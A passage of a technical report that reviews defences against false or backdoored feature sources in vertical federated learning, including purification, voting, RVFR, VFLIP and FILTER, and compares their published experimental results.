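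In the earlier example with readings (t, 2t, t, 2t + s, t + s), one false source can make s impossible to recover. But if any two readings are deleted, the other three still determine t. The readings that the server received, (2, 4, 2, 7, 9), were consistent with both s = 3 and s = 7, but t was 2 in either case. A classifier that uses only t would therefore be safe from any one false source, even though the recovery condition fails for the complete vector. Computing this recoverable part is also NP-hard in general, and the result does not cover curved manifolds.

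## How well has recovery worked in experiments?

The recovery theorems depend on conditions that are hard to check for real features, so the evidence for purification comes largely from experiments. Liu and colleagues compared purification with several other defences on two datasets, and it usually had the highest robust accuracy, which is the share of cases classified correctly under attack.

### The data and the attacks

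In the NUS-WIDE task, a server labels each picture as buildings, grass, animal, water or person. One source has 360 image features, another has the remaining 274, and two more have 500 text features each. Every source condenses its data to 60 numbers. Liu and colleagues trained on 60,000 examples and tested on 1,000 for targeted attacks and 10,000 for untargeted ones. The ExtraSensory task, described earlier, has ten sources, with 1,721 training and 465 test examples from one user.

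All defences used the same feature extractors. Projection and purification also used the same autoencoder and classifier, so any difference between their results comes from the purification step.

In the targeted attack, the attacker repeatedly changes the false block in the direction that makes the classifier favour a chosen label. That label was "grass" on NUS-WIDE and the opposite of the true label on ExtraSensory. The attacker knows the classifier and the honest blocks, and can change the false block by any amount.

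The untargeted attack is feature flipping, described earlier, in which a false source multiplies its honest block by a negative number. The size of that number is the amplification.

### One false source

The table gives robust accuracy under the targeted attack when only the last source is false. That source is text on NUS-WIDE and the time of day on ExtraSensory. The ± figures are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs.

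| Defence | NUS-WIDE | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 ± 0.3% | 40.4 ± 16.9% |
| Projection | 81.3 ± 1.2% | 53.6 ± 35.7% |
| Randomized smoothing | 41.8 ± 6.3% | 42.4 ± 17.9% |
| Smoothing of the false block only | 48.7 ± 10.1% | 42.0 ± 17.8% |
| Randomized ablation | 65.3 ± 5.3% | 59.6 ± 27.5% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 ± 1.9% | 19.8 ± 34.1% |
| Adversarial training, one block at a time | 7.3 ± 1.2% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
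| Purification | 83.7 ± 0.9% | 79.0 ± 5.0% |

On NUS-WIDE, purification beat projection by only 2.4 percentage points, so most of the protection came from the autoencoder and the classifier trained on its output. On ExtraSensory, the gap was 25.4 points, but the spread in projection's results was even larger. Projection must have worked well in some runs and failed badly in others, and purification's clearest benefit there was that it failed less often.

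Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked examples, did worse than no defence on ExtraSensory. Smoothing helped little there even when the server knew which block was false, probably because random noise cannot hide a very large change.

On NUS-WIDE, under feature flipping with an amplification of 10, purification scored 82.1 ± 0.7% and adversarial training scored 80.8 ± 2.5%. Projection scored 64.3 ± 11.1%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 68.4 ± 17.5%. One would expect this if projection spreads the error from the false block to the honest ones.

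Classification accuracy is only indirect evidence of recovery, since a classifier can be right even if the server restores a block badly. The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* therefore also compares the recovered features with those recovered from the honest vector. Purification had a much smaller error than projection on almost all of the first 1,000 NUS-WIDE test cases.

### Missing blocks and combined attacks

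For ExtraSensory, the supplement also reports accuracies when sources are silent. In the rows with a false source, the false source is again the time of day, and flipping has an amplification of 10.

| Silent sources | Attack | No defence | Projection | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 83.5 ± 0.7% | 86.2 ± 0.8% | 85.7 ± 0.4% |
| Audio | None | 84.2 ± 1.0% | 86.2 ± 1.0% | 86.1 ± 0.8% |
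| Audio, phone state | None | 83.2 ± 0.8% | 85.5 ± 1.5% | 85.5 ± 0.3% |
| Audio, phone accelerometer | None | 78.9 ± 3.1% | 81.5 ± 0.7% | 82.2 ± 2.0% |
| None | Flipping | 69.6 ± 8.8% | 75.0 ± 4.4% | 82.6 ± 2.7% |
| Audio, phone accelerometer | Flipping | 60.1 ± 6.2% | 68.8 ± 8.2% | 80.1 ± 4.0% |
| Audio | Targeted | 38.3 ± 15.7% | 52.6 ± 38.9% | 79.1 ± 4.5% |
| Audio, phone state | Targeted | 36.0 ± 17.7% | 75.2 ± 7.6% | 81.1 ± 2.6% |
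| Audio, phone accelerometer | Targeted | 25.2 ± 17.3% | 65.6 ± 6.6% | 71.6 ± 9.0% |

The rows without a false source provide little evidence that filling in blocks helps. When every source was honest and present, purification was 2.2 points better than no defence, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder removing small noise. With silent sources, it led by between 1.9 and 3.3 points. Filling in therefore added at most about one point, which is well within the spreads. Audio also seems to matter little for recognising sitting, as the undefended classifier did no worse without it.

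The evidence is stronger when one source is corrupted and others are missing. Purification had the highest average in all of these cases, although it lost 7.4 points under the targeted attack when audio and the phone accelerometer were both missing. Projection's average rose from 52.6% to 75.2% when phone state was missing as well as audio. Losing an uncorrupted source should not normally help, so the rise probably reflects projection's instability between runs.

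On NUS-WIDE, purification had no clear lead over the next-best defence against the combined attack, which removed the first image source and corrupted the last text source, leaving two of the four sources intact. Against the targeted version, purification scored 71.8 ± 2.0% and projection 70.7 ± 2.5%. Against the flipping version, purification scored 74.1 ± 2.3% and randomized ablation 73.6 ± 4.6%.

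### How many false sources?

Liu and colleagues also increased the number of false sources on ExtraSensory, using feature flipping with an amplification of 10. Purification remained very accurate when phone state, environment and time of day were all false, whereas the accuracy of adversarial training had already dropped sharply. Purification's accuracy clearly fell when audio became the fourth false source, but it stayed well above that of the other defences.

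The dimension limit given earlier allows a rough comparison. For a linear subspace of dimension r, the server can correct any q false blocks of size d only if r ≤ (M − 2q)d. The table shows values of (M − 2q)d, which were calculated for this report and are not from the paper.

| False sources q | NUS-WIDE, (4 − 2q) × 60 | ExtraSensory, (10 − 2q) × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 320 |
| 1 | 120 | 256 |
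| 2 | 0 | 192 |
| 3 | – | 128 |
| 4 | – | 64 |

In the tests, purification coped with one false source on NUS-WIDE and three on ExtraSensory. Both exceed the maximum q, which is 0 on NUS-WIDE and 2 on ExtraSensory when r equals the code width of 150.

These results are consistent with the count, because the manifold may have far fewer than 150 dimensions. If it had 25, the top of the range that Ansuini and colleagues estimated for image classifiers, then by the count recovery could tolerate one false source on NUS-WIDE and four on ExtraSensory. The tests also used only particular false sources and attacks. And the server only has to output the right label, which it may do even when the reconstruction is poor.

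Curvature, by contrast, can reduce the number of false sources the server can correct. The difference between two vectors in a linear subspace has r free coordinates, but two points on a curved manifold can vary separately, so a pair has 2r. Requiring the points to agree in M − 2q blocks imposes (M − 2q)d equations, and if there are fewer equations than free coordinates, distinct points may satisfy them all. With r = 150, a pair has 300 free coordinates, but allowing for one false source on ExtraSensory leaves only 256 equations. A curved manifold that really used all 150 dimensions might therefore not allow the server to correct even one arbitrary false source. With r = 25, a pair has only 50 free coordinates, and the limit of four false sources still holds.

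The fall in accuracy with four false sources may be due to too little redundancy in the features, a search that stopped at a local minimum, or audio being harder to correct than the other three blocks. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Gaps in the tests

The main gap concerns the attacker's knowledge. As Liu and colleagues describe the targeted attack, it minimises

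ℓ(f(h_false, h_honest), y_target),

where f is the classifier and ℓ is its loss, a measure of how far the prediction is from the target label. The false and honest blocks enter the classifier directly, and the formula contains no purification step. Yet the defended classifier receives D(E(l̂)), where l̂ is the purified vector. An adaptive attack would account for how each change in the false block alters l̂, and might prefer a small change near the manifold to a large one that purification removes. The 83.7% and 79.0% therefore show how purification copes with strong attacks on the classifier, but not with an attack on purification itself.

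The choice of false sources matters too. In the ExtraSensory results that Liu and colleagues describe, time of day is always false, and the larger attacks add environment, phone state and audio. None of these sources measures movement directly. A server that ignored the time of day might have done almost as well as one that recovered it, but the tests don't compare the two. An attack on several motion sensors would be a harder test, since their readings probably contain most of the information about sitting.

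The ExtraSensory test set is also small, with 465 cases. If these were independent, an accuracy of 79% would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. The actual error is probably larger, because successive minutes from one person are not independent. Larger tests are slow because purification takes a few seconds per case. At three seconds each, the 10,000 NUS-WIDE cases for untargeted attacks would take more than eight hours.

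### Voting over subsets of sources

Randomized ablation doesn't recover features. Levine and Feizi introduced it in 2020 to protect image classifiers against attacks that change a few pixels, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to sources. The server trains a classifier on random subsets of K blocks, with the other blocks set to zero. At prediction time it classifies many such random subsets and returns the most common answer.

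The idea is that most subsets should contain no false source. With q false sources out of M, the fraction of clean subsets is

C(M − q, K) / C(M, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Liu and colleagues chose K = 2 for NUS-WIDE and K = 4 for ExtraSensory by tuning. One false source then leaves 50% of the subsets clean on NUS-WIDE and 60% on ExtraSensory. In the worst case, every subset with the false source votes for the wrong label, so on ExtraSensory more than 83% of the clean subsets would have to vote correctly. On NUS-WIDE, even unanimous clean subsets could only tie.

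Smaller subsets resist more false sources. With three false sources out of ten, 17% of the subsets are clean for K = 4, 47% for K = 2 and 70% for K = 1. But a classifier that receives only one or two blocks has less information and cannot use relations between the other blocks. For the treadmill runner whose phone lies beside the machine, most of the single-sensor votes might be for the wrong activity.

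Liu and colleagues also object that a classifier cannot distinguish a missing block filled with zeros from a block whose features really are zero. They add that choosing K well requires some idea of how many sources are false, and that even without an attack, the vote may differ from the prediction of a classifier that uses every block.

In principle, ablation has the advantage of needing redundancy only about the label. Suppose every sensor reveals whether a person is sitting but also has many private factors. The server could not restore a false block, but a vote could still give the right label. In the ExtraSensory tests without false sources, ablation scored between 80.6% and 82.4%, and it did no worse when the phone accelerometer was silent. Under the targeted attack, it averaged about 60%, with spreads of nearly 30 points.

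### Methods for missing blocks alone

Recovery can use simpler methods when the server can identify which values are missing and the rest are assumed to be correct. *Latent-Space Inpainting for Packet Loss Concealment in Collaborative Object Detection* (Bajić, 2021) studied a system in which a camera computes features from an image and sends them to a server, which finds and labels the objects. Some packets get lost on the way. The test used 5,000 images and loss rates from 5% to 30%. When the server replaced the missing values with zeros, losing 5% of the packets lowered the detection score from 0.56 to about 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1.

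Bajić compared two ways of filling in missing feature values. Low-rank completion assumes that the whole array of features has a simple linear structure and repeatedly adjusts the missing values to fit it. Inpainting, a technique for repairing damaged pictures, extends the surrounding values into the gaps.

| Method | Average gain in detection score | Seconds per feature array |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank completion, 50 steps | 0.10 | 17.1 |
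| Low-rank completion, 250 steps | 0.31 | 83.2 |
| Inpainting, first method | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Inpainting, second method | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Inpainting was more accurate than the longer version of low-rank completion and about 600 times faster, which shows that a general low-dimensional assumption can work less well than more specific knowledge of the features. Inpainting works because neighbouring image features tend to be similar, and a lost packet removes only eight rows from a feature map whose other rows may still arrive. If an entire source sends nothing, its block has no surviving neighbours and the server has to rely on relations between sources, so the result does not show that inpainting would beat an autoencoder at filling in features for a watch that sends nothing.

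Gao, Wan and colleagues, in *Complementary Knowledge Distillation for Robust and Privacy-Preserving Model Serving*, avoid filling gaps altogether. In their setting, one organisation has the labels and some features, and the others supply additional features. Its own model makes a first prediction f₀. Each other organisation k sends a correction hₖ, and the final score is

f₀ + a × Σ λₖhₖ / Σ λₖ,

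where a is a fixed weight, the λₖ are learned, and the sums include only the organisations that respond. During training, the first organisation's model also learns to imitate the combined prediction, in the hope of retaining some knowledge when the others are absent. Gao and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious participants.

The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For advertising clicks in the Criteo dataset, AUC was 76.6% when all four other organisations responded, 74.5% when one did and 72.5% when none did. An ordinary model trained only on the first organisation's data reached 72.2%. On the other three datasets, which cover clicks, film ratings and deaths in hospital, imitation likewise added only 0.2 to 0.4 points over the ordinary model when no other organisation responded.

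The small gains point to a limit on any method that fills in missing blocks. A filled-in block is computed from the blocks that arrived, so it cannot add information about the label and helps only if the classifier would otherwise handle the gap badly.

### When sources send class probabilities

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025), published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, provides an independent test of purification. Each source runs its own complete classifier on the same input and sends the server a probability for each class. Because all sources report on the same classes, the server can combine their probabilities with a median or trimmed mean in this setting.

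With 17 sources, of which up to four are false, a trimmed mean provably gives the same answer as the average of the honest probabilities if the leading class's average probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least 5.6σ. Here σ is the largest standard deviation of the honest sources' probabilities for any class. If the leader is ahead by 0.5, the guarantee requires σ to be below about 0.09, so it applies only when the honest sources largely agree.

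Dhasade and colleagues built a learned defence called DeepSet-TM. A small network transforms each source's probabilities, a trimmed mean combines the results, and another network turns the combination into a prediction. They trained the networks against randomly chosen groups of false sources. Because the order of the sources makes no difference, they had far fewer attacks to consider during training. The design suits interchangeable classifiers but not sources of different kinds, such as a gyroscope and a microphone.

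They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are image datasets with 10 and 100 classes, and on AG-News, a dataset of news articles. The table gives average accuracies with 17 sources. In the columns for accuracy under attack, four sources are false and each figure is the lowest over six attacks.

| Dataset | Purification, no attack | Projection, no attack | DeepSet-TM, no attack | Best simple average, attacked | DeepSet-TM, attacked |
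|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.0% | 74.1% | 70.5% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.3% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News | 87.7% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

Under attack, purification did poorly on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, raising the amplification of a single flipped source from 1 to 16, or the number of false sources from one to four, reduced purification's accuracy nearly to the 10% expected from guessing. A second attack, in which false sources vote for the runner-up class, caused large drops on CIFAR-10 and AG-News but smaller ones on CIFAR-100. Projection did even worse than purification.

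The collapse with one false source out of 17 is surprising, because the size of the corruption should not matter if the condition of Theorem 2 holds and the search finds the global minimum. At least one of these must have failed. Liu and colleagues found purification robust at similar amplifications, but their false sources were much less directly related to the label than those in the test by Dhasade and colleagues, where every source in effect sends a vote for a class.

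The comparison also favours DeepSet-TM because the two methods received different inputs. Purification worked on logits, the unbounded scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities, so the attacker could make them very large. DeepSet-TM received the probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. A server could convert logits to probabilities before purifying them, which might remove much of the difference. The test is therefore good evidence against purifying raw logits but weaker evidence against purification in general.

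DeepSet-TM's reported results may overstate its robustness. On AG-News it scored 83.2% against an attack that follows the gradient of the whole defence, but only 77.5% against a simpler one in which false sources vote for an implausible class. The gradient attack could have produced the same false votes, so it did not find the most damaging ones, and a better search might lower accuracy below 77.5%.

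Dhasade and colleagues also tried a version of randomized ablation on CIFAR-100, with training data spread more unevenly across sources. In each of 100 rounds, the server discarded four random sources and combined the other 13. Across five attacks, this raised a plain average's lowest accuracy from 44.5% to 49.1% but barely changed a trimmed mean's. DeepSet-TM reached 56.7%. The modest gains make sense because a random draw removes all four false sources only once in 2,380 rounds on average, so almost every round still included at least one.

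## What if some sources were already corrupted during training?

The purification results so far depend on an autoencoder trained on clean features. In vertical federated learning, however, a dishonest source may also corrupt the training data. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of an insurer that assesses applicants with a wearable-device company and a healthcare centre. The device company could plant a backdoor during training and later use it to get an ineligible applicant approved.

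The insurer holds the labels, so the device company cannot change them, but it can add a trigger, such as a fixed pattern of numbers, to its blocks for applicants it believes are labelled "approve". The classifier learns to associate the trigger with approval, and the company can then add the trigger to its block for any applicant. The attack requires some knowledge of the labels. Zhao and colleagues argue that a real attacker may not know what the server is predicting, and that no existing attack would work without such knowledge.

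### How false features enter the learned manifold

An autoencoder trained on these vectors can learn to reconstruct the trigger. A vector that contains the trigger then lies near the learned manifold, so purification barely changes it and the trigger reaches the classifier intact.

A few extreme samples can do even more damage. Suppose the server fits a line to 199 honest vectors of the form (t, 2t, 3t), where t² averages 1, and the attacker adds the single vector (0, 0, 300). Ordinary principal component analysis minimises squared errors, so this one vector pulls the fitted line almost onto the third axis. The server would then rebuild the honest vector (2, 4, 6) as roughly (0.0, 0.1, 6.1). With a two-number code, the server would learn the plane containing both directions. It would rebuild honest vectors correctly, but the third source could send any number without causing a reconstruction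 error.

A server that starts with clean data can face the same problem later if it retrains its autoencoder to keep up with drifting sensors. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who changes a sensor's readings gradually until the detector accepts the planned attack as normal. A source that inflates its readings by another 5% before each retraining will more than double them in 15 rounds. Such poisoning may be hard in practice. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an autoencoder trained on data from a water-treatment test plant resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset.

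### Finding the subspace despite corrupted samples

For a linear subspace, a server can tolerate some poisoned samples without knowing which they are. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, put one sample in each column of a matrix H and write

H = L + C,

where the honest columns of L lie in an r-dimensional subspace and C is zero except in the corrupted columns. Their method minimises

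‖L‖_* + λ Σⱼ ‖Cⱼ‖₂, subject to H = L + C.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖_* is the sum of the singular values of L, which measure how far the data extend in each principal direction. It is used in place of the number of dimensions because it is easier to minimise. The second term is the sum of lengths from the earlier sections, but taken over samples instead of sources.

The method needs several honest samples to support each direction of the subspace. If L = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, the squared length of row j of V measures how much the subspace depends on sample j. With n samples, of which a fraction β are corrupted, the incoherence condition is

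maxⱼ ‖Vᵀeⱼ‖₂² ≤ μr / ((1 − β)n),

where eⱼ selects sample j. The best possible value of μ is 1, which means that the subspace depends equally on every honest sample. Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the subspace exactly, and identifies the corrupted samples outside it, if

β/(1 − β) ≤ 9/(121μr).

For μ = 1 and r = 10, this allows about 0.74% of samples to be corrupted, or 443 out of 60,000. If all samples also contain a little noise, the constant 121 becomes 1,024, the limit falls to about 0.09%, and the recovery is only approximate.

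No method can succeed in general once β reaches 1/(r + 1), which is 9.1% for r = 10. For r = 10, the samples could then fall into eleven equal groups, each along its own direction, and any one of the groups could be the corrupted one. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues requires β to be about twelve times smaller than this limit.

Rare events reduce the tolerance further. If one factor, such as a fall, varies in only m honest samples, then μr is at least (1 − β)n/m, and the theorem allows at most 9m/121 corrupted samples in total. With fewer than 14 recorded falls, it allows none, so the server cannot safely distinguish a rare but real pattern from a planted one.

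Xu and colleagues recover the subspace but not the corrupted samples, because nothing remains to recover when an entire sample is corrupted. When features come from several sources, however, a poisoned sample usually still contains some uncorrupted blocks of features.

### The four stages of RVFR

*RVFR*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues, combined robust subspace recovery with purification a year before *CoPur*, which came from largely the same team. It assumes that only a few training samples contain the trigger and that only a few sources are corrupted. The server uses the first assumption to learn the manifold and the second to repair the poisoned samples.

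The server first trains each source's feature extractor separately, with a temporary classifier that receives only that source's blocks. This stops a false source from influencing the honest extractors through the shared classifier. The server then stores the final block from every source for every training sample.

In the second stage, the server disconnects from the sources and trains a robust autoencoder on the stored vectors. It minimises

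‖E(L)‖₂,₁ + λ Σⱼ ‖Cⱼ‖₂, subject to H = L + C and D(E(L)) = L.

The first term treats each code number's values across all samples as a vector and adds up the lengths of these vectors, which pushes unnecessary code numbers towards zero. In practice, Liu and colleagues replace the constraint D(E(L)) = L with a penalty and alternate between updating L and the network.

The server next purifies every training vector by minimising the same sum of block errors as in the first stage of *CoPur*'s search. If the fifth source in the earlier example sends 12 instead of 2 in a few samples, the robust autoencoder should still learn the ratio 1:2:1:2:1, and purification can then change the 12 back to 2.

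Finally, the server trains its classifier on the purified vectors and the original labels. If purification has removed the trigger, the classifier can't learn to associate it with the attacker's label. The server also purifies each new vector at prediction time.

The subspace theorem in *RVFR* covers only linear autoencoders with no activation functions or bias terms, orthonormal weight matrices, and a code of exactly r numbers. If the conditions of Xu and colleagues also hold, the global minimum gives the same subspace as robust principal component analysis. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no such guarantee exists for curved manifolds. Their recovery theorem for individual vectors allows a curved manifold but assumes that the autoencoder has already learned it correctly.

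Experiments with images give some reason to think that a network can learn a curved manifold without clean data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Autoencoders for Collective Corruption Removal*, trained autoencoders on images in which 10% to 40% of the pixels contained salt-and-pepper noise. Their simplest method minimises the sum of absolute reconstruction errors,

‖H − D(E(H))‖₁.

A linear version would generally fail, because its output would be a linear function of the corrupted input and would usually retain some of the corruption. A second version divides this sum by the square root of the sum of squared errors, so multiplying all errors by the same number doesn't change the result.

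On CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, the second version raised the average signal-to-noise ratio from 15.1 to 38.2 decibels, making the squared error roughly 200 times smaller. An earlier robust autoencoder by Zhou and Paffenroth reached 22.4 decibels. Reducing the training set from 50,000 images to 10,000 lowered the simplest method's ratio on new images from 36.4 to 21.9 decibels.

Noise that varies randomly from image to image is much easier to remove than a backdoor trigger, because it has no pattern for a network to learn. A trigger repeats in many samples, so an autoencoder can represent it with very little of its latent code.

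### Results with four sources and with two

Liu and colleagues tested *RVFR* on NUS-WIDE, once with two image sources and two text sources and once with one of each. The last source, which held text, was corrupted in both cases. Its trigger was a value of 1 in the last text feature, and its target label was "buildings". They compared *RVFR* with two simpler defences that alter the gradients, which the server sends to the sources as training feedback.

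| Defence | Accuracy, four sources | Backdoor success, four sources | Accuracy, two sources | Backdoor success, two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 49.3% | 86.6% | 99.3% |
| Random noise in the gradients | 85.3% | 31.7% | 82.4% | 35.3% |
| Smaller gradient entries removed | 86.2% | 12.7% | 84.4% | 23.5% |
| *RVFR* | 83.5% | 3.6% | 86.2% | 9.5% |

*RVFR* had the lowest backdoor success in both settings. It reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points with four sources but only 0.4 with two. These results are encouraging, but they come from one dataset and one attack, with no measure of variation between runs. Liu and colleagues also did not test the stages separately, so it is unclear how much the robust autoencoder contributed. Training the sources separately may have weakened the backdoor on its own.

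The recovery theorem does not cover the two-source result, because it requires more than half the sources to be honest, which with two sources means both. If image and text disagree, either could be the honest one, and the block-weight condition would require each block to outweigh the other, which is impossible.

The backdoor can fail even when purification doesn't recover the correct features. An attack counts as successful only if the server predicts "buildings". If purification turns a picture of an animal with a false text block into a vector that the server classifies as "water", the attack has failed but the prediction is still wrong. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the server predicted the true label in the attacked cases.

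### Predicting each block from the others

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the poisoned training data differently. In the attacks it covers, the trigger appears during training only in samples with the target label. At prediction time, the attacker adds it to samples with other labels, so the false block appears next to honest blocks that it never appeared with in training. For example, if the target label is "aeroplane", the server might receive a trigger from one source and parts of a horse image from the others.

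*VFLIP* detects such combinations with a masked autoencoder, a network that receives a vector with some blocks set to zero and predicts the missing ones. The server trains it on the vectors from the last round of joint training, including the poisoned ones. For half of the training, the network predicts a random block from all the others, and for the other half it predicts one block from a single other block.

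At prediction time, every source's block serves as a check on every other. Let R(hⱼ) be the vector that the network predicts when it receives only block j. The anomaly score of block i according to block j is

sⱼ→ᵢ = ‖[R(hⱼ)]ᵢ − hᵢ‖₂.

The threshold for source i is the mean of its scores on the training data plus ρ standard deviations, with ρ = 2 for most datasets. Each score above the threshold is a vote against the block, and the server rejects a block with more than N/2 votes, where N is the number of sources. If a block's training scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 6. With four sources, all three others have to vote against the block for the server to reject it, so scores of 7, 8 and 9 would lead to rejection, but 5, 8 and 9 would not.

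The server sets the rejected blocks to zero, runs the remaining ones through the masked autoencoder, and gives the classifier the predicted vector. The prediction replaces every block, including those from honest sources, so it can remove a faint trigger even if the server rejects nothing.

Cho and colleagues tested *VFLIP* on three image datasets, as well as on NUS-WIDE and a bank-marketing dataset. They report that it reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. The table gives some of their results against VILLAIN, an attack that adds a repeating pattern to the false source's block. In these results, the attacker knows the training labels.

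| Dataset | False sources | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, *VFLIP* | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, *VFLIP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 4 | 75.5% | 73.9% | 99.8% | 2.8% |
| NUS-WIDE | 1 of 4 | 82.4% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 6.3% |
| Bank marketing | 1 of 4 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 8 | 71.6% | 68.4% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| NUS-WIDE | 3 of 8 | 82.8% | 80.6% | 100.0% | 7.9% |
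| Bank marketing | 3 of 8 | 93.6% | 90.3% | 100.0% | 17.1% |

The attacker in these tests poisoned 50% of the available samples, presumably those with the target label. On CIFAR-10, half of one class is 5% of all samples, far above the 0.74% in the earlier example for robust principal component analysis. Protection remained stable when Cho and colleagues raised the share to 90%. This makes sense because *VFLIP* relies on the trigger being absent from samples with other labels, not on poisoned samples being rare.

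An attacker who knows the defence can target that requirement. Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who also adds the trigger to some samples with other labels in the last round of training, so that the masked autoencoder learns to accept those combinations. As the attacker did this more often, attack success against *VFLIP* rose slightly. But success against an undefended server fell sharply, because the classifier associated the trigger less strongly with the target label.

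The test shows that this strategy has a drawback, but it covers only one way an attacker could adapt. The attacker could instead try to choose false blocks that agree with the honest ones at prediction time.

### Rejecting a block or weighing it

*VFLIP* either keeps or rejects each block, whereas *RVFR* fits all the blocks together and lets large disagreements remain in a few of them. The two approaches can fail in different cases. Suppose the honest readings from the five sources are (t, 2t, t, 2t, t) with t = 2, but sources 2 and 4 both send 10. Minimising the sum of absolute errors gives the wrong answer, t = 5, because those sources have larger coefficients. With perfect pairwise predictions, however, sources 1, 3 and 5 all vote against each false reading. Three votes exceed 5/2, so the server rejects both readings and recovers t = 2.

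If sources 1, 3 and 5 are false and all send the value 5, the vote rejects the two honest readings. Minimising absolute errors gives the correct answer in this case. *VFLIP* assumes that fewer than half the sources are false, so this case lies outside its threat model.

Voting can also miss relations among several sources. Suppose two sources send a, two send b, and the fifth sends a + b, where a and b vary independently and widely. If the honest vector is (2, 2, 3, 3, 5) and the fifth source sends 9, minimising absolute errors restores the 5. But none of the other four sources determines a + b on its own, so 9 may look normal when compared with each one separately. *VFLIP* trains its network to predict a block from all the others but does not use that prediction in its scoring rule.

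A rejected block cannot influence the result, however large its numbers are, and rejection takes only a few passes through the network instead of a search for each case. Errors do more damage, though. Rejecting an uncorrupted block loses all of that source's private information, and keeping a corrupted one can distort the whole reconstruction. With two sources, the published voting rule can never reject anything, because rejecting a block takes more than one vote and each block can receive only one.

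### An independent test

Zhao and colleagues found much weaker results for *VFLIP* when they tested it on data divided more realistically between sources. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, so failures on rare classes lower the score as much as failures on common ones. The figures are averages over nine attacks and all target classes. The last column shows the attack success expected from a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is one divided by the number of classes.

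| Dataset | Sources | Clean macro-F1, no defence | Clean macro-F1, *VFLIP* | Attack success, *VFLIP* | Attack success, constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2 | 83.7% | 22.4% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 62.8% | 0.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 41.9% | 5.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Satellite | 16 | 63.7% | 18.7% | 30.6% | 25.0% |
| NUS-WIDE | 5 | 78.1% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

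*VFLIP* lowered attack success on all five datasets, but it made the classifier nearly useless on most of them. The values in the last two columns are so close that the server may have given almost every case the same label. On NUS-WIDE, the macro-F1 was 41.94% with or without the trigger, which also fits this explanation.

The settings, rather than masked prediction itself, may have caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 settings on every dataset, and a badly trained autoencoder can return nearly the same vector for every case. Cho and colleagues had already found that the method was sensitive to how it was trained. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 70–73% to 25–41% when they omitted the task of predicting one block from a single other block.

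Two of the datasets also have only two sources, too few for the original voting rule to reject a block. Zhao and colleagues still report strong detection on one of these datasets, Vehicle, so they presumably adapted the rule. The number of sources cannot explain the poor result on Satellite, which has 16.

They also measured how well the server predicted the true labels of attacked samples. On Vehicle, this score was 35.7% without a defence and 21.3% with *VFLIP*, so *VFLIP* prevented many targeted errors but did not recover the correct predictions. None of the eight defences they tested performed well on clean data, kept attack success low and recovered the correct predictions on every dataset. They did not test *RVFR*.

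### Filtering training samples without recovery

A server can also try to remove a backdoor without restoring any features. *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, AAAI 2026) does this by looking for suspicious training samples. It never predicts one block from another, so it does not rely on redundancy between sources.

It uses two filters during the last part of training. The first compares blocks from the same source with the same label. If several are almost identical, they may all contain a trigger that replaced the original features, so the server assigns random labels to the samples in the largest such group.

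The second filter compares two classifiers. The original one has probably learned the backdoor by then, so its loss is low on poisoned samples. The server therefore trains a new classifier on the 15% of samples in each batch with the highest loss, which are less likely to contain the trigger. It then gradually admits more samples, choosing those with the highest values of

score = loss_old / |loss_old − loss_new|.

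A poisoned sample should have a low score because the old classifier fits it well and the new one does not. In the last rounds, the server shuffles the labels of the lowest-scoring 10% and trains on them too, which weakens any remaining link between the trigger and the target label. It then uses the new classifier for predictions.

Hu and colleagues ran their main tests with two sources, one of them false, so a majority vote was impossible. On CIFAR-10, *FILTER* reduced the success of the VILLAIN attack from 91.0% to 10.5%, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.7%. In further CIFAR-10 tests, it reduced VILLAIN's success from 97.6% to 5.4% with four sources and from 90.6% to zero with eight. With two sources, *FILTER* was less effective against BadVFL, an attack that moves the features of one class towards those of another. BadVFL's success fell from 73.1% to 23.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.9%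 to 27.3% on MNIST. Hu and colleagues attribute such weaker results to the original classifier not learning the attack well, which leaves the poisoned samples without the unusually low loss that the filter relies on. They did not compare *FILTER* with *VFLIP* or *RVFR*.

*FILTER* also protects against a narrower threat than feature recovery does. It makes the classifier less likely to respond to a trigger planted in training, but the server still passes every new block to the classifier unchanged. *FILTER* would therefore not defend against a source that behaves honestly throughout training and then sends arbitrary false numbers.

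## When do false features fit the manifold?

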